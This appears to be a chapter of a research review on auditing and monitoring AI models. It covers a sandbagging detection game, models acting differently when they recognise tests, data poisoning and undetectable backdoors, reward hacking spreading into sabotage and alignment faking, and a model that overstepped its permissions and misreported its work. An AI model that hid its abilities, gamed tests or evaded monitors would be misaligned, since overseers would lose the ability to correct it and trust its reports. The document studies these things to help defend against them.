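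The blue team was right about one model in five at first and about two in five at the end. Guessing by coin toss would have been right half the time on average, slightly better than the team's final result. The team's estimates of how likely each model was to be sandbagging are probably more extreme than its real beliefs, because winning required an estimate of at least 90% for each sandbagging model and no more than 50% for each honest one.

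In the first phase, the blue team concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, and its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. Prompts meant to draw out hidden ability helped some honest models more than they helped Cedar. A probe for deception pointed to Cedar, but the team couldn't confirm that the probe was measuring the right thing and gave it little weight.

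Fine-tuning worked much better. After training on a single correct example, Cedar improved sharply on many tests. The researchers later found that the same method would have raised Oak's score on the cybersecurity test by about 35 points, but the blue team ran out of time to try it. An honest model, Baobab, also gained 10 points on a set of science questions, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything.

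Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than proving it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune a model on the test task before trusting a low capability score. They caution that underperformance tied to a trigger may be easier to train away than a model's own decision to hold back. They give no general detection rate because they had only one blue team and ten models. Five of those models were simpler ones from a practice game, in which the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and accused no honest ones.

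### What a run of clean tests can rule out

Even a model with no wish to hide anything may have faults too rare for an audit to find. Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability p. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

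p ≈ 3/n

The 300 clean attempts for a 1% limit at a checkpoint came from this calculation. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%, which still allows for 10,000 failures in ten million uses. To lower the bound to ten failures in ten million uses, auditors would need about three million clean tests. One failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The real failure rate may be far below the bound. But the bound can also be too low, because the formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use.

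Auditors often write a few scenarios and generate many variants of each. Suppose 3,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios in 30 wordings each. If the model responds the same way to every wording of a scenario, the auditors have only 100 independent tests, and the bound is about 3% instead of 0.1%.

Users also make requests that no auditor thought of. If the model always fails on a kind of request that makes up 1% of use but none of the tests, it can pass every test and still fail 100,000 times in ten million uses. Failures in use also tend to come in groups. A user who finds a prompt that makes the model fail can repeat it and share it, and many copies of an agent may make the same mistake at once. A fault tied to a secret trigger may never appear in ordinary tests, however many are run.

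More realistic tests can reduce some of these problems. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one that supplements the company's targeted tests. Staff take past conversations with an earlier model, protect the users' privacy, and have the new model answer in the same contexts. The post *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating* gives results for GPT-5.4. When the frequency of a category of behaviour in real use changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A set of deliberately challenging prompts predicted it 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

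That is good evidence that difficult prompts are a poor guide to ordinary use. Auditors still need them to find out what a determined attacker could achieve. Old conversations also can't include the new uses that a more capable model will attract. The 3/n bound applies to simulated conversations too, so the developer can't reliably detect very rare failures without replaying millions of conversations.

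### When the model recognises the test

A developer also learns little from a clean result if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied this problem. The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters for its task. They trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting.

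They then tested the models in more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built separately from the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested.

To test whether reasoning about being tested affected the models' behavior, the researchers edited the models' chains of thought. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed this reasoning and rarer when they added it. The analysis required seeing the models' hidden reasoning, and Apollo could take part because OpenAI gave it limited access.

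A small calculation shows how badly awareness could distort the result. Let a be the share of tests that the model recognises, r₁ its rate of covert action in those tests, and r₂ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and does so 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 35% of tests, the measured rate of covert action is 13%. If training raises the share it recognises to 98%, the measured rate drops to 0.4%, although the model would still act covertly in 20% of comparable real situations. These figures are invented and extreme. OpenAI suggests only that awareness of being tested could explain some of the reduction.

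OpenAI also tested the trained model on conversations representative of real use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. The company measured deception differently in this test, so the result isn't directly comparable with the thirtyfold reduction. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller. The training probably made the model more honest, but by much less than the thirtyfold figure suggests.

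Later studies differ on how much awareness changes behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that reasoning about being tested had little effect on the benchmark answers of open-weight models. Aranguri and Bloom found that such reasoning made one of these models, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. The effect may well depend on the model and the kind of test, so a developer can't assume it is small.

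### Measuring awareness in 2026

Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models ranked the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

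Li and colleagues' benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A set of questions that worked well on one model could work badly on another. The models also rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, whatever the task, so a careless choice of transcripts can change the ranking. Li and colleagues adjust for both effects. However, a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted during a task.

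Developers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often its chain of thought mentions it. This can be seriously misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's comparison of two Anthropic models, in which Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested without prompting in 11.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. When AISI asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.5 recognised the test 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Some of that increase may come from the question itself, which could lead a model to notice what it had missed. Still, a developer who counted only the mentions would have thought that Opus 4.6 was less aware of being tested than Opus 4.5.

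A model's activations might reveal awareness of being tested that it doesn't mention. To test this on a model whose awareness they could check, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and not to mention this belief in its reasoning. They tried ten probes, activation oracles and 22 versions of a third method on activations from before the symbol appeared, but none predicted the symbol reliably.

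This should have been a fairly easy case, because the model relied on obvious cues. It produced the symbol on 99.7% of questions from a standard exam-style benchmark, but on only 5% of prompts from a set of harmful requests. The experiment is therefore better evidence about recognising exam questions than about recognising alignment tests. But if the methods fail on exam questions, auditors have little reason to trust them on subtler cases.

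### Attempts to correct for awareness

Auditors can correct for a model's awareness of being tested by suppressing it. They find a pattern in the activations that seems to represent being tested, subtract it, and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and found, as quoted in Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, while results on other tests changed little. This may mean that the ordinary tests made the model look too safe. Or the model may use its suspicion of being tested to recognise misuse, in which case it would be just as careful with real users.

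Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card, the model's activations suggested that it was aware of being tested in about 29% of audit scenarios. Suppressing this awareness made the model more cooperative with misuse, as before, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with suppression, Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. That is somewhat reassuring, but suppression is only as good as the method for finding the awareness, and the result from Donnelly and colleagues is a reason to doubt that method.

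Another correction is to make the test harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares how often models showed signs of suspecting a test in OpenAI's evaluations and in real use. These signs were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment tests as in real use, while the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This correction looks more dependable because it doesn't require anyone to interpret the model's activations correctly. It works best for ordinary conversations. A test of whether an agent would attack a power station has to be artificial, and a capable model may recognise that.

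Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, if the model concludes that its actions will have no real consequences. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes a possible case in AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra. In simulated cybersecurity work, with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off, Astra completed unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in 29.2% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI said that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of the behaviour, but still counted it as a failure because the instructions specified what was out of bounds. That seems right, because an agent that ignores its limits whenever it believes a situation is simulated could do harm when it is mistaken.

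### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Pre-release testing led OpenAI to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. The company announced the decision on 28 September, saying the model had not met its standards for safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The tests had found two main problems: the model didn't always accurately report what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its authorized task without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to external tools or services when this could be unsafe. The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permissions and letting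 it work through obstacles.

The comparison with an earlier model probably made the decision easier. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report didn't name them. Auditors need far fewer tests to show that a common fault has become more common than to rule out a rare one. If the old model failed 5% of the time and the new one 10%, about 500 tests of each would usually be enough to show the difference. The faults also appeared openly in the tests, so the auditors didn't have to overcome the kind of concealment that defeated the blue team in AISI's game.

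According to Jain, OpenAI applies a particularly high standard to models it releases to users. The decision concerned a public release, so it doesn't protect against escapes before release, like those in July and September.

OpenAI planned to find out what caused the decline and to keep refining the underlying model. A later pass on the two evaluations will mean more if OpenAI removes that cause than if it trains the model on the evaluations themselves.

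## Faults that only one kind of check can catch

Testing showed that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes overstepped its permissions, but OpenAI still had to find out what in the training had caused this. Other faults show up only when someone tests the finished model. The table compares the two kinds of check on six faults.

| Fault | Checks during training | Audit of the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Can remove it, if a filter recognises it | Usually misses it unless auditors find the trigger |
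| Reward hacking | Can trace it to the task that rewards it | Can measure it on new tasks, but may miss what else the model learned from it |
| Planted backdoor | Can prevent it only by controlling the training process itself | Finds many simple ones, but some are provably out of reach |
| Dangerous capability | Gives early warning, but from an unfinished model | Gives the better estimate, though still a lower limit |
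| Harm during the run | Can prevent or stop it | Comes too late |
| Faults that appear only with new tools or users | Cannot see them | Sees them only if auditors try the same tools and uses |

### What the weights leave out

A finished model's weights are the sum of every change that training made:

final weights = starting weights + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

Training changes a model's weights through many updates, and an auditor who has only the final weights can see at most the sum of those updates. The training records (the data, the model's attempts, their rewards and the saved checkpoints) show what produced each update. Different training histories can lead to nearly the same sum, so the auditor generally can't work back from the weights to the document or task that caused a fault.

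Auditors can isolate the changes from one training stage by subtracting the weights saved before it from the weights saved after it. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses these changes to judge whether supervised fine-tuning taught a model to comply with harmful requests. The test compares them with the changes in reference models whose training the researchers know, and it never runs the suspect model. Given one model trained to comply and one trained to refuse, it ranked the first as more suspicious about 99% of the time. The method only works if someone has kept a trustworthy checkpoint from before the fine-tuning.

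### Poisoned documents

Poisoning means planting text in the training data to teach the model something its developer doesn't want. This can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, examines how many documents this takes. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and planted documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them.

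The planted text therefore becomes harder to find as models grow. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the planted documents are about as long as the others, staff reading at random would need to read about 86,000 documents from the smallest model's training data to have a 95% chance of finding one, and nearly 1.9 million from the largest model's.

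A filter checks every document, so rarity is less of a problem. If it caught 98% of the 250 planted documents, 5 would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor. But a filter has to be designed for the text it is meant to catch, and a classifier trained to find dangerous biology can't be expected to flag these documents. Monitoring the weights during training can also miss backdoors. According to *BackFlush* (2026), one method that looks for unusual drift between checkpoints treats early poisoning as normal and fails to detect backdoors introduced after the initial training.

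Auditors face a different difficulty, because the poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger. In further experiments by Souly and colleagues, phrases that merely resembled the trigger rarely set off the backdoor, so auditors can't rely on near misses to guide their search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers.

The study doesn't show that such backdoors would remain in a released assistant. The researchers didn't put their poisoned models through realistic later training, and when they continued to train some models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

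### Tracing a hack to its source

Auditors can detect reward hacking by giving the model new tasks, but they will find it harder to discover why the model hacks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an RL run in which the developers examined the agents' attempts and repaired the training tasks throughout, making 305 fixes across 114 sets of tasks. Some public coding tasks leaked their answers, for example by leaving the correct repair in the project's stored history. The developers had audited the tasks before the run, but they discovered more faults as the agents became better at finding reward.

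Staff have to read the model's attempts as well as the scores to find such faults. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis of web agents that violated a written policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. A score that measures only success doesn't show these violations, whether it comes from training or an audit.

Records can also show a fault developing. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) measured how often two models from the o3-mini family were deceptive about tools as RL went on. The rate rose in the model that learned to hack and fell in the one that didn't.

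Records from one training stage may not be enough, however. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that hacking can begin before RL, which then amplifies it and spreads it to unfamiliar kinds of task. A developer who checked only the RL records would probably fix the wrong stage.

### How reward hacking spread to other misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues told models about certain hacks, either in the prompt or in synthetic documents. They then trained the models by RL on Anthropic's own coding tasks, where the hacks worked. The models that learned to hack also misbehaved in ways the tasks had never rewarded. They cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developer's aims. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment.

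Anthropic then gave the models ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misbehaviour fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the model worked as an agent. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have thought the safety training had solved the problem.

Three changes to training helped: preventing the hacks, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but it seems to stop associating hacking with being malicious. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation prompting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, and that Anthropic has started to use it in training Claude.

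Attempts to reproduce the study have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI trained four open-weight models for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Most runs produced hacking, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The results again depended heavily on the test. One model gave misaligned answers to 2.5% of simple questions, but framed a human colleague for breaking financial rules in 65% of trials of an agentic scenario. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit.

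*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports more success with inoculation prompts, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Models trained with these prompts behaved about as well as models that had never learned to hack. Training on tasks without the loopholes also kept misbehaviour low. Nobody has yet explained why inoculation worked in this experiment but not clearly in AISI's. Removing the loophole doesn't depend on how the model interprets its instructions, so it looks like the safer choice when the developer knows where the loophole is.

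Inoculation can also leave the misbehaviour in place but tie it to a cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they asked it unrelated questions with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned. Similar and opposite prompts did not have this effect. They used supervised fine-tuning, so the figure may not carry over to RL.

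The same pattern appeared in models trained on a mix of harmful and ordinary examples. After GPT-4o was trained on data that was 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template. An auditor who didn't know about the insecure code would have had little reason to try the template. Training records can therefore help auditors choose which cues to test.

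### Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

Someone who runs the training can do more than someone who slips documents into the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, such a person can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the finished model detects. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

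The proof gives "undetectable" an exact meaning. Let D be any test whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model. Then

|P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags an honest model)| ≤ ε

where ε becomes negligible as the mathematical problem behind the backdoor gets larger. If a test flags 60% of the backdoored models, it will also flag almost exactly 60% of the honest ones, so the result tells the auditor nothing.

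There are two versions of the result, and they rest on different assumptions:

- If auditors can only send inputs and read outputs, the proof covers any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature, which nobody can produce without the key. Auditors can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.
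- If auditors also have the weights and the training data, the proof covers two simple kinds of network that rely on randomly chosen features. For one kind it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For the other it assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern hidden in random data.

In the second version, the attacker uses the agreed training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Staff who watched the data and the code would see nothing wrong. To prevent the backdoor, someone else would have to supply the random numbers or check that they were generated honestly, and the trainer would have to prove that it had carried out the computation correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this takes considerably more computing than the training itself. This arrangement also suits a client who only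 rents computing power better than one who relies on the trainer's expertise.

The stronger proof doesn't cover the networks used in ordinary language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) lists later proofs for some image-recognition networks and a class of deep networks. The results also don't suggest that an ordinary model is likely to contain such a backdoor, since someone who controlled the training would have to build it deliberately.

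Poisoned data gives an attacker less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If those examples were enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. So an attacker cannot install a rule this way if it is too hard for that defender to learn. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which an auditor who only suspects a backdoor does not have. Kaneko notes that reconstructing the rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor.

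In practice, auditors can find many backdoors. Khilar cites a method that runs the suspect model and caught 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm. Khilar's own method, which doesn't run the model, ranks tokens by how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to them, compared with a few clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method failed when the attacker knew the test and trained the model to pass it, much as models learned to evade detectors that were part of their training reward.

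Backdoors from pretraining may be harder to find by looking inside the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that they can work through the components the model normally uses to process language, so a search for unusual activations could miss them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a model with a harmless trigger that switches its output from English to French. After the trigger, language probes still classify the model's internal state as English well into its later layers.

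### Dangers that come from a combination of stages

A dangerous capability may depend on several stages of training. A model could learn about software flaws in pretraining, learn to follow instructions in supervised fine-tuning, and in RL become persistent enough to carry out a long attack. Tests after the first two stages might find little danger, so a low score at a checkpoint is only weak evidence that the finished model lacks the capability.

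The clearest experimental examples of such faults concern misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model before RL by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model seemed to accept this view and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to hack in RL, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for models that had never seen the documents. One test had shown some misalignment before RL, but most of it appeared only after both the document training and RL.

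Golechha and colleagues found a similar effect by accident. A configuration error combined their two ways of telling a model about the hacks: synthetic documents and hints in the prompt. Average misalignment was not notably higher than before, but the combination produced their most extreme examples of it.

Good early training can make a later fault harder to detect. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. The model hacked less on one set of simple tasks, but it still learned to hack in coding tasks when RL rewarded hacking. Monitors then caught a smaller share of its hacks than they did for a model without the earlier training. A developer who had tested the monitors only on the original model would have overestimated how much they would catch.

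### Harm before the audit and faults after it

An audit comes too late to prevent harm during development, such as the breach of Hugging Face, though it may reveal the tendency that led to the harm. Knowing a rule may not be enough to make a model follow it. Khursheed and colleagues note that the agents had acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

After release, a model's abilities can change even if its weights don't. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. It then completes the whole task about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If a better prompt raises the success rate for each step to 97%, the model completes the task 54% of the time. If a new tool instead reveals each mistake and lets the model retry that step once, the rate for each step rises to 99% and the rate for the whole task to 82%. These figures optimistically assume that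 the steps and the retries are independent. Even so, an audit without the tool could judge an ability minor when users will find it reliable.

New tools can also weaken a model's safety training. *ClawSafety* (2026) hypothesizes that safety learned in chat doesn't fully carry over to agents. It cites research on models that refused too many requests in chat but, as agents, could still obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they worked on. The agentic tests in Anthropic's study of reward hacking also suggest this.

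No check during training can detect a fault that depends on a tool nobody has connected yet. Auditors can test the model with the tools that users are likely to have, and the developer can repeat the audit before adding a new tool. This is harder with an open-weight model, because the developer may never learn what people have connected it to.

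## Delay, computing cost and staff time

A developer's checks delay releases, increase computing bills and take up staff time. The delays are easier to compare if we separate the time from a fault to its detection, from detection to a stop, and from the end of training to release.

| Check | Fault to detection | Detection to stop | End of training to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping | No direct effect, but longer if the model learns to evade the detector | No effect | Shorter if it prevents faults that would need repair |
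| Monitoring | Shorter, sometimes a matter of minutes | No effect, unless the monitor can order a stop | Little effect |
| Gate | At most the time between gates, if the test catches the fault | Close to zero, because the run is already waiting | Shorter if staff repair faults earlier |
| Audit | Long for a fault that began early in training | Does not apply, because the run is over | Longer by the audit and any repairs |

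A gate also makes the training run itself longer, before the last of these delays begins.

### From a fault to a stop

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging the activity, which may be well after the fault. If OpenAI meets its goal of reviewing frontier RL runs at least every 30 minutes, a fault just after one check could go unnoticed for 30 minutes. The alert could take another 30, and staff would have 30 more to rule out a false alarm. With 35 seconds to cut off the model's output, the whole sequence would take about an hour and a half at worst.

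An earlier version of the system had no such upper limit. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the monitoring that OpenAI used internally until 21 July. Diario TI reports that this monitoring reviewed an agent only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could go unreviewed indefinitely. About 10% of the Codex activity that OpenAI meant to monitor may also have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses the testers found.

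After the September escape, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. That is nearly 100 times as long as it took to detect the escape and stop the run. Doing both sooner would have given the model less time to do damage, but OpenAI would still have had to repair its containment before restarting.

### What the 20% estimate covers

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's output takes roughly 20% as much computing as producing that output, and says the figure varies substantially between workloads.

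eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) treats this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which is too high. If monitoring adds 20 units of computing to every 100 it covers, it takes up 20/120 of the total, or one sixth. An RL run also needs computing for the weight updates, which don't go through the monitors. If inference makes up 70% of a run's computing, monitoring adds 14% to the run. If such runs make up 30% of everything the developer computes, it adds about 4% to the whole bill.

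Those two shares are invented. OpenAI hasn't said how much of its computing it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out, so outsiders can't work out the total. The estimate is also from August, and by late October frontier RL runs were skipping the probes that use little computing, so the computing needed to monitor those runs may be quite different.

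The only figures on staff workload come from an older monitor for OpenAI's internal coding agents, so they cover models in use, not training runs. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026) reports that this monitor checked tens of millions of agent runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts that needed human review, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. That is about seven reviews a day, which would keep roughly one person busy if each took an hour.

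Covering nights and weekends takes more people than reading the alerts does. A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed at all times needs more than four people working 40 hours each. The August procedure pages the safety, security and research teams, and keeping someone from each team at a desk at all times would take at least 13 people. On-call staff who can sleep between alerts cost less, but only if alerts are rare.

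### The pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from producing output in any research job that could run code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It did not restart the largest planned run until 28 August, at least ten days after the two-week pause had ended, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

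OpenAI describes the cost and delays to its frontier research as "great" but gives no amount. If a run's chips cost $1 million a day, an 11-day stop would cost $11 million with all of them idle, or $5.5 million with half of them moved to other work. Delaying later models could cost much more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the August pause would affect later releases but that new models would still come out soon, according to The Next Web. Customers may therefore not notice the delay until long after the pause.

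Pausing can also delay the research that would make training safer. When OpenAI moved its research jobs into more secure environments in August, it prioritized safety and alignment work, but a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting. The September stop covered evaluations as well as training.

### The computing cost of shaping

Data filtering probably costs very little by comparison. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token, while running a model takes about 2. If s is the share of the text that the classifier reads, C the number of weights in the classifier and N the number in the model being trained, then

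filtering cost / training cost ≈ (s × 2C) / (6N)

In *Deep Ignorance*, a word search selected about 8% of the documents for a classifier to check, and the trained models had 6.9 billion weights. Assuming the classifier had 400 million weights, filtering would take about 0.15% of the computing used for training. If the classifier read every document, it would take about 1.9%. This share shrinks as the trained model grows, because the classifier can stay the same size.

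Other forms of shaping cost more. The gradient masking that Shilov and colleagues tested slowed general learning by 5 or 6%, so a developer with a pretraining bill of $50 million might need about $3 million more to reach the same level. Shaping can also weaken abilities the developer wanted to keep. When Jin and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge from one model, it also became worse at school mathematics, though further fine-tuning restored most of the loss. A filter that turns out to be too strict can also be expensive to correct, because the developer has to train further on the missing material or start again.

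### How long an audit takes

The labour for an audit costs little compared with training. In AISI's sandbagging game, the blue team had 240 person-hours in total. At an assumed rate of $250 an hour, that labour would cost $60,000.

The cost of automated tests depends on how rare a failure the developer wants to rule out. By the earlier 3/n rule, an upper bound of p on the failure rate takes about 3/p clean tests. If each costs k, the total is

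3k / p

At $2 a test, a bound of 0.1% costs $6,000 and one of one in a million costs $6 million. Many of these tests can run at once, so with enough computing power they don't have to take long.

Work by people is harder to speed up. A team of four would need seven and a half working days to do the 240 hours of work in AISI's game. Even with that much time, the team in the game misjudged most of the models, and it had to answer only one question about each, rather than the many that a real audit covers.

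Some auditors have had even less time. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving testers of its new models only days, sometimes less than a week. Testers of GPT-4 had six months in 2023. One tester called the change reckless, and some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

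OpenAI replied that safety remained a priority and pointed to automated tools and tests on nearly final models. Automation lets testers try more cases in a week. Testing a nearly final model lets them start before training ends, which delays the release less, but they may miss a fault that the last changes introduce. A company that releases several models a year would have trouble keeping up if testers spent six months on each. Still, automation and early testing don't help much with a fault that takes a person two weeks to find.

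The 2025 report may not describe OpenAI's current practice. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its new safety cases and its demands for more evidence during training "slow the pace of model releases". It didn't say by how much, or how much time testers now get.

### When monitoring pays for itself

A developer can estimate whether monitoring is worth its cost on money alone. Let I be the computing bill for the work it monitors and o the overhead as a share of that bill, so that monitoring costs oI. Let p be the chance of a serious fault, c the share of such faults that monitoring catches early, and L the loss the developer avoids by catching one early. The expected saving is cpL, so monitoring pays when

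oI < cpL

or, solved for p, when

p > oI / (cL)

In this example, o = 0.2, I = $50 million, c = 0.5 and L = $100 million, all invented except the overhead, o. Monitoring costs $10 million and saves an average of $50 million for each serious fault that occurs, so it is worth its cost only if the chance of such a fault exceeds 20%.

This counts only the developer's own losses. If early detection also spares outsiders a harm worth H, the condition becomes oI < cp(L + H), and the break-even chance falls quickly:

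| Harm to outsiders avoided | Monitoring pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| $100 million | 10% |
| $400 million | 4% |
| $9.9 billion | 0.2% |

Suppose p is 10% and H is $400 million. Monitoring costs the developer $10 million and saves it an expected $5 million, so on money alone the developer shouldn't monitor. The expected saving for everyone combined is $25 million, so monitoring is clearly worth it overall. The law can close this gap by requiring monitoring or by making the developer pay for the harm.

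The calculation also assumes that the developer uses either full monitoring or none. Suppose a cheaper version with an overhead of 5% catches 30% of serious faults. It costs $2.5 million and, counting only the developer's own losses, pays for itself if p exceeds 8.3%. Upgrading to the full version costs another $7.5 million and catches another 20% of serious faults, which is worthwhile only if p exceeds 37.5%. At p = 25%, full monitoring saves the developer money compared with no monitoring, but the cheaper version saves more. If the calculation includes $400 million of harm to outsiders, the upgrade is worthwhile once p exceeds 7.5%.

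Nobody knows p well. L should include only the costs that a developer avoids by catching a fault early, and the 11-day stop in September shows that some costs remain. If a fault costs $100 million when found late and $30 million when found early, L is $70 million rather than $100 million, and the break-even chance rises from 20% to about 29%. c should count only faults that staff stop in time, so slow decisions reduce it even if the monitor is fast.

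### False alarms, retraining and late pressure

False alarms add to the cost of monitoring. In the earlier example with two layers of detectors, a run of a million episodes produced about ten false alarms. If each one stopped the run for six hours, and each day of delay cost $1 million, the stops would cost $2.5 million in total. That would raise the break-even chance in the first calculation from 20% to 25%.

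Monitoring can also delay customers, because OpenAI uses similar monitors on released models with Astra's abilities. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that these monitors might interrupt legitimate work, particularly long tasks. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

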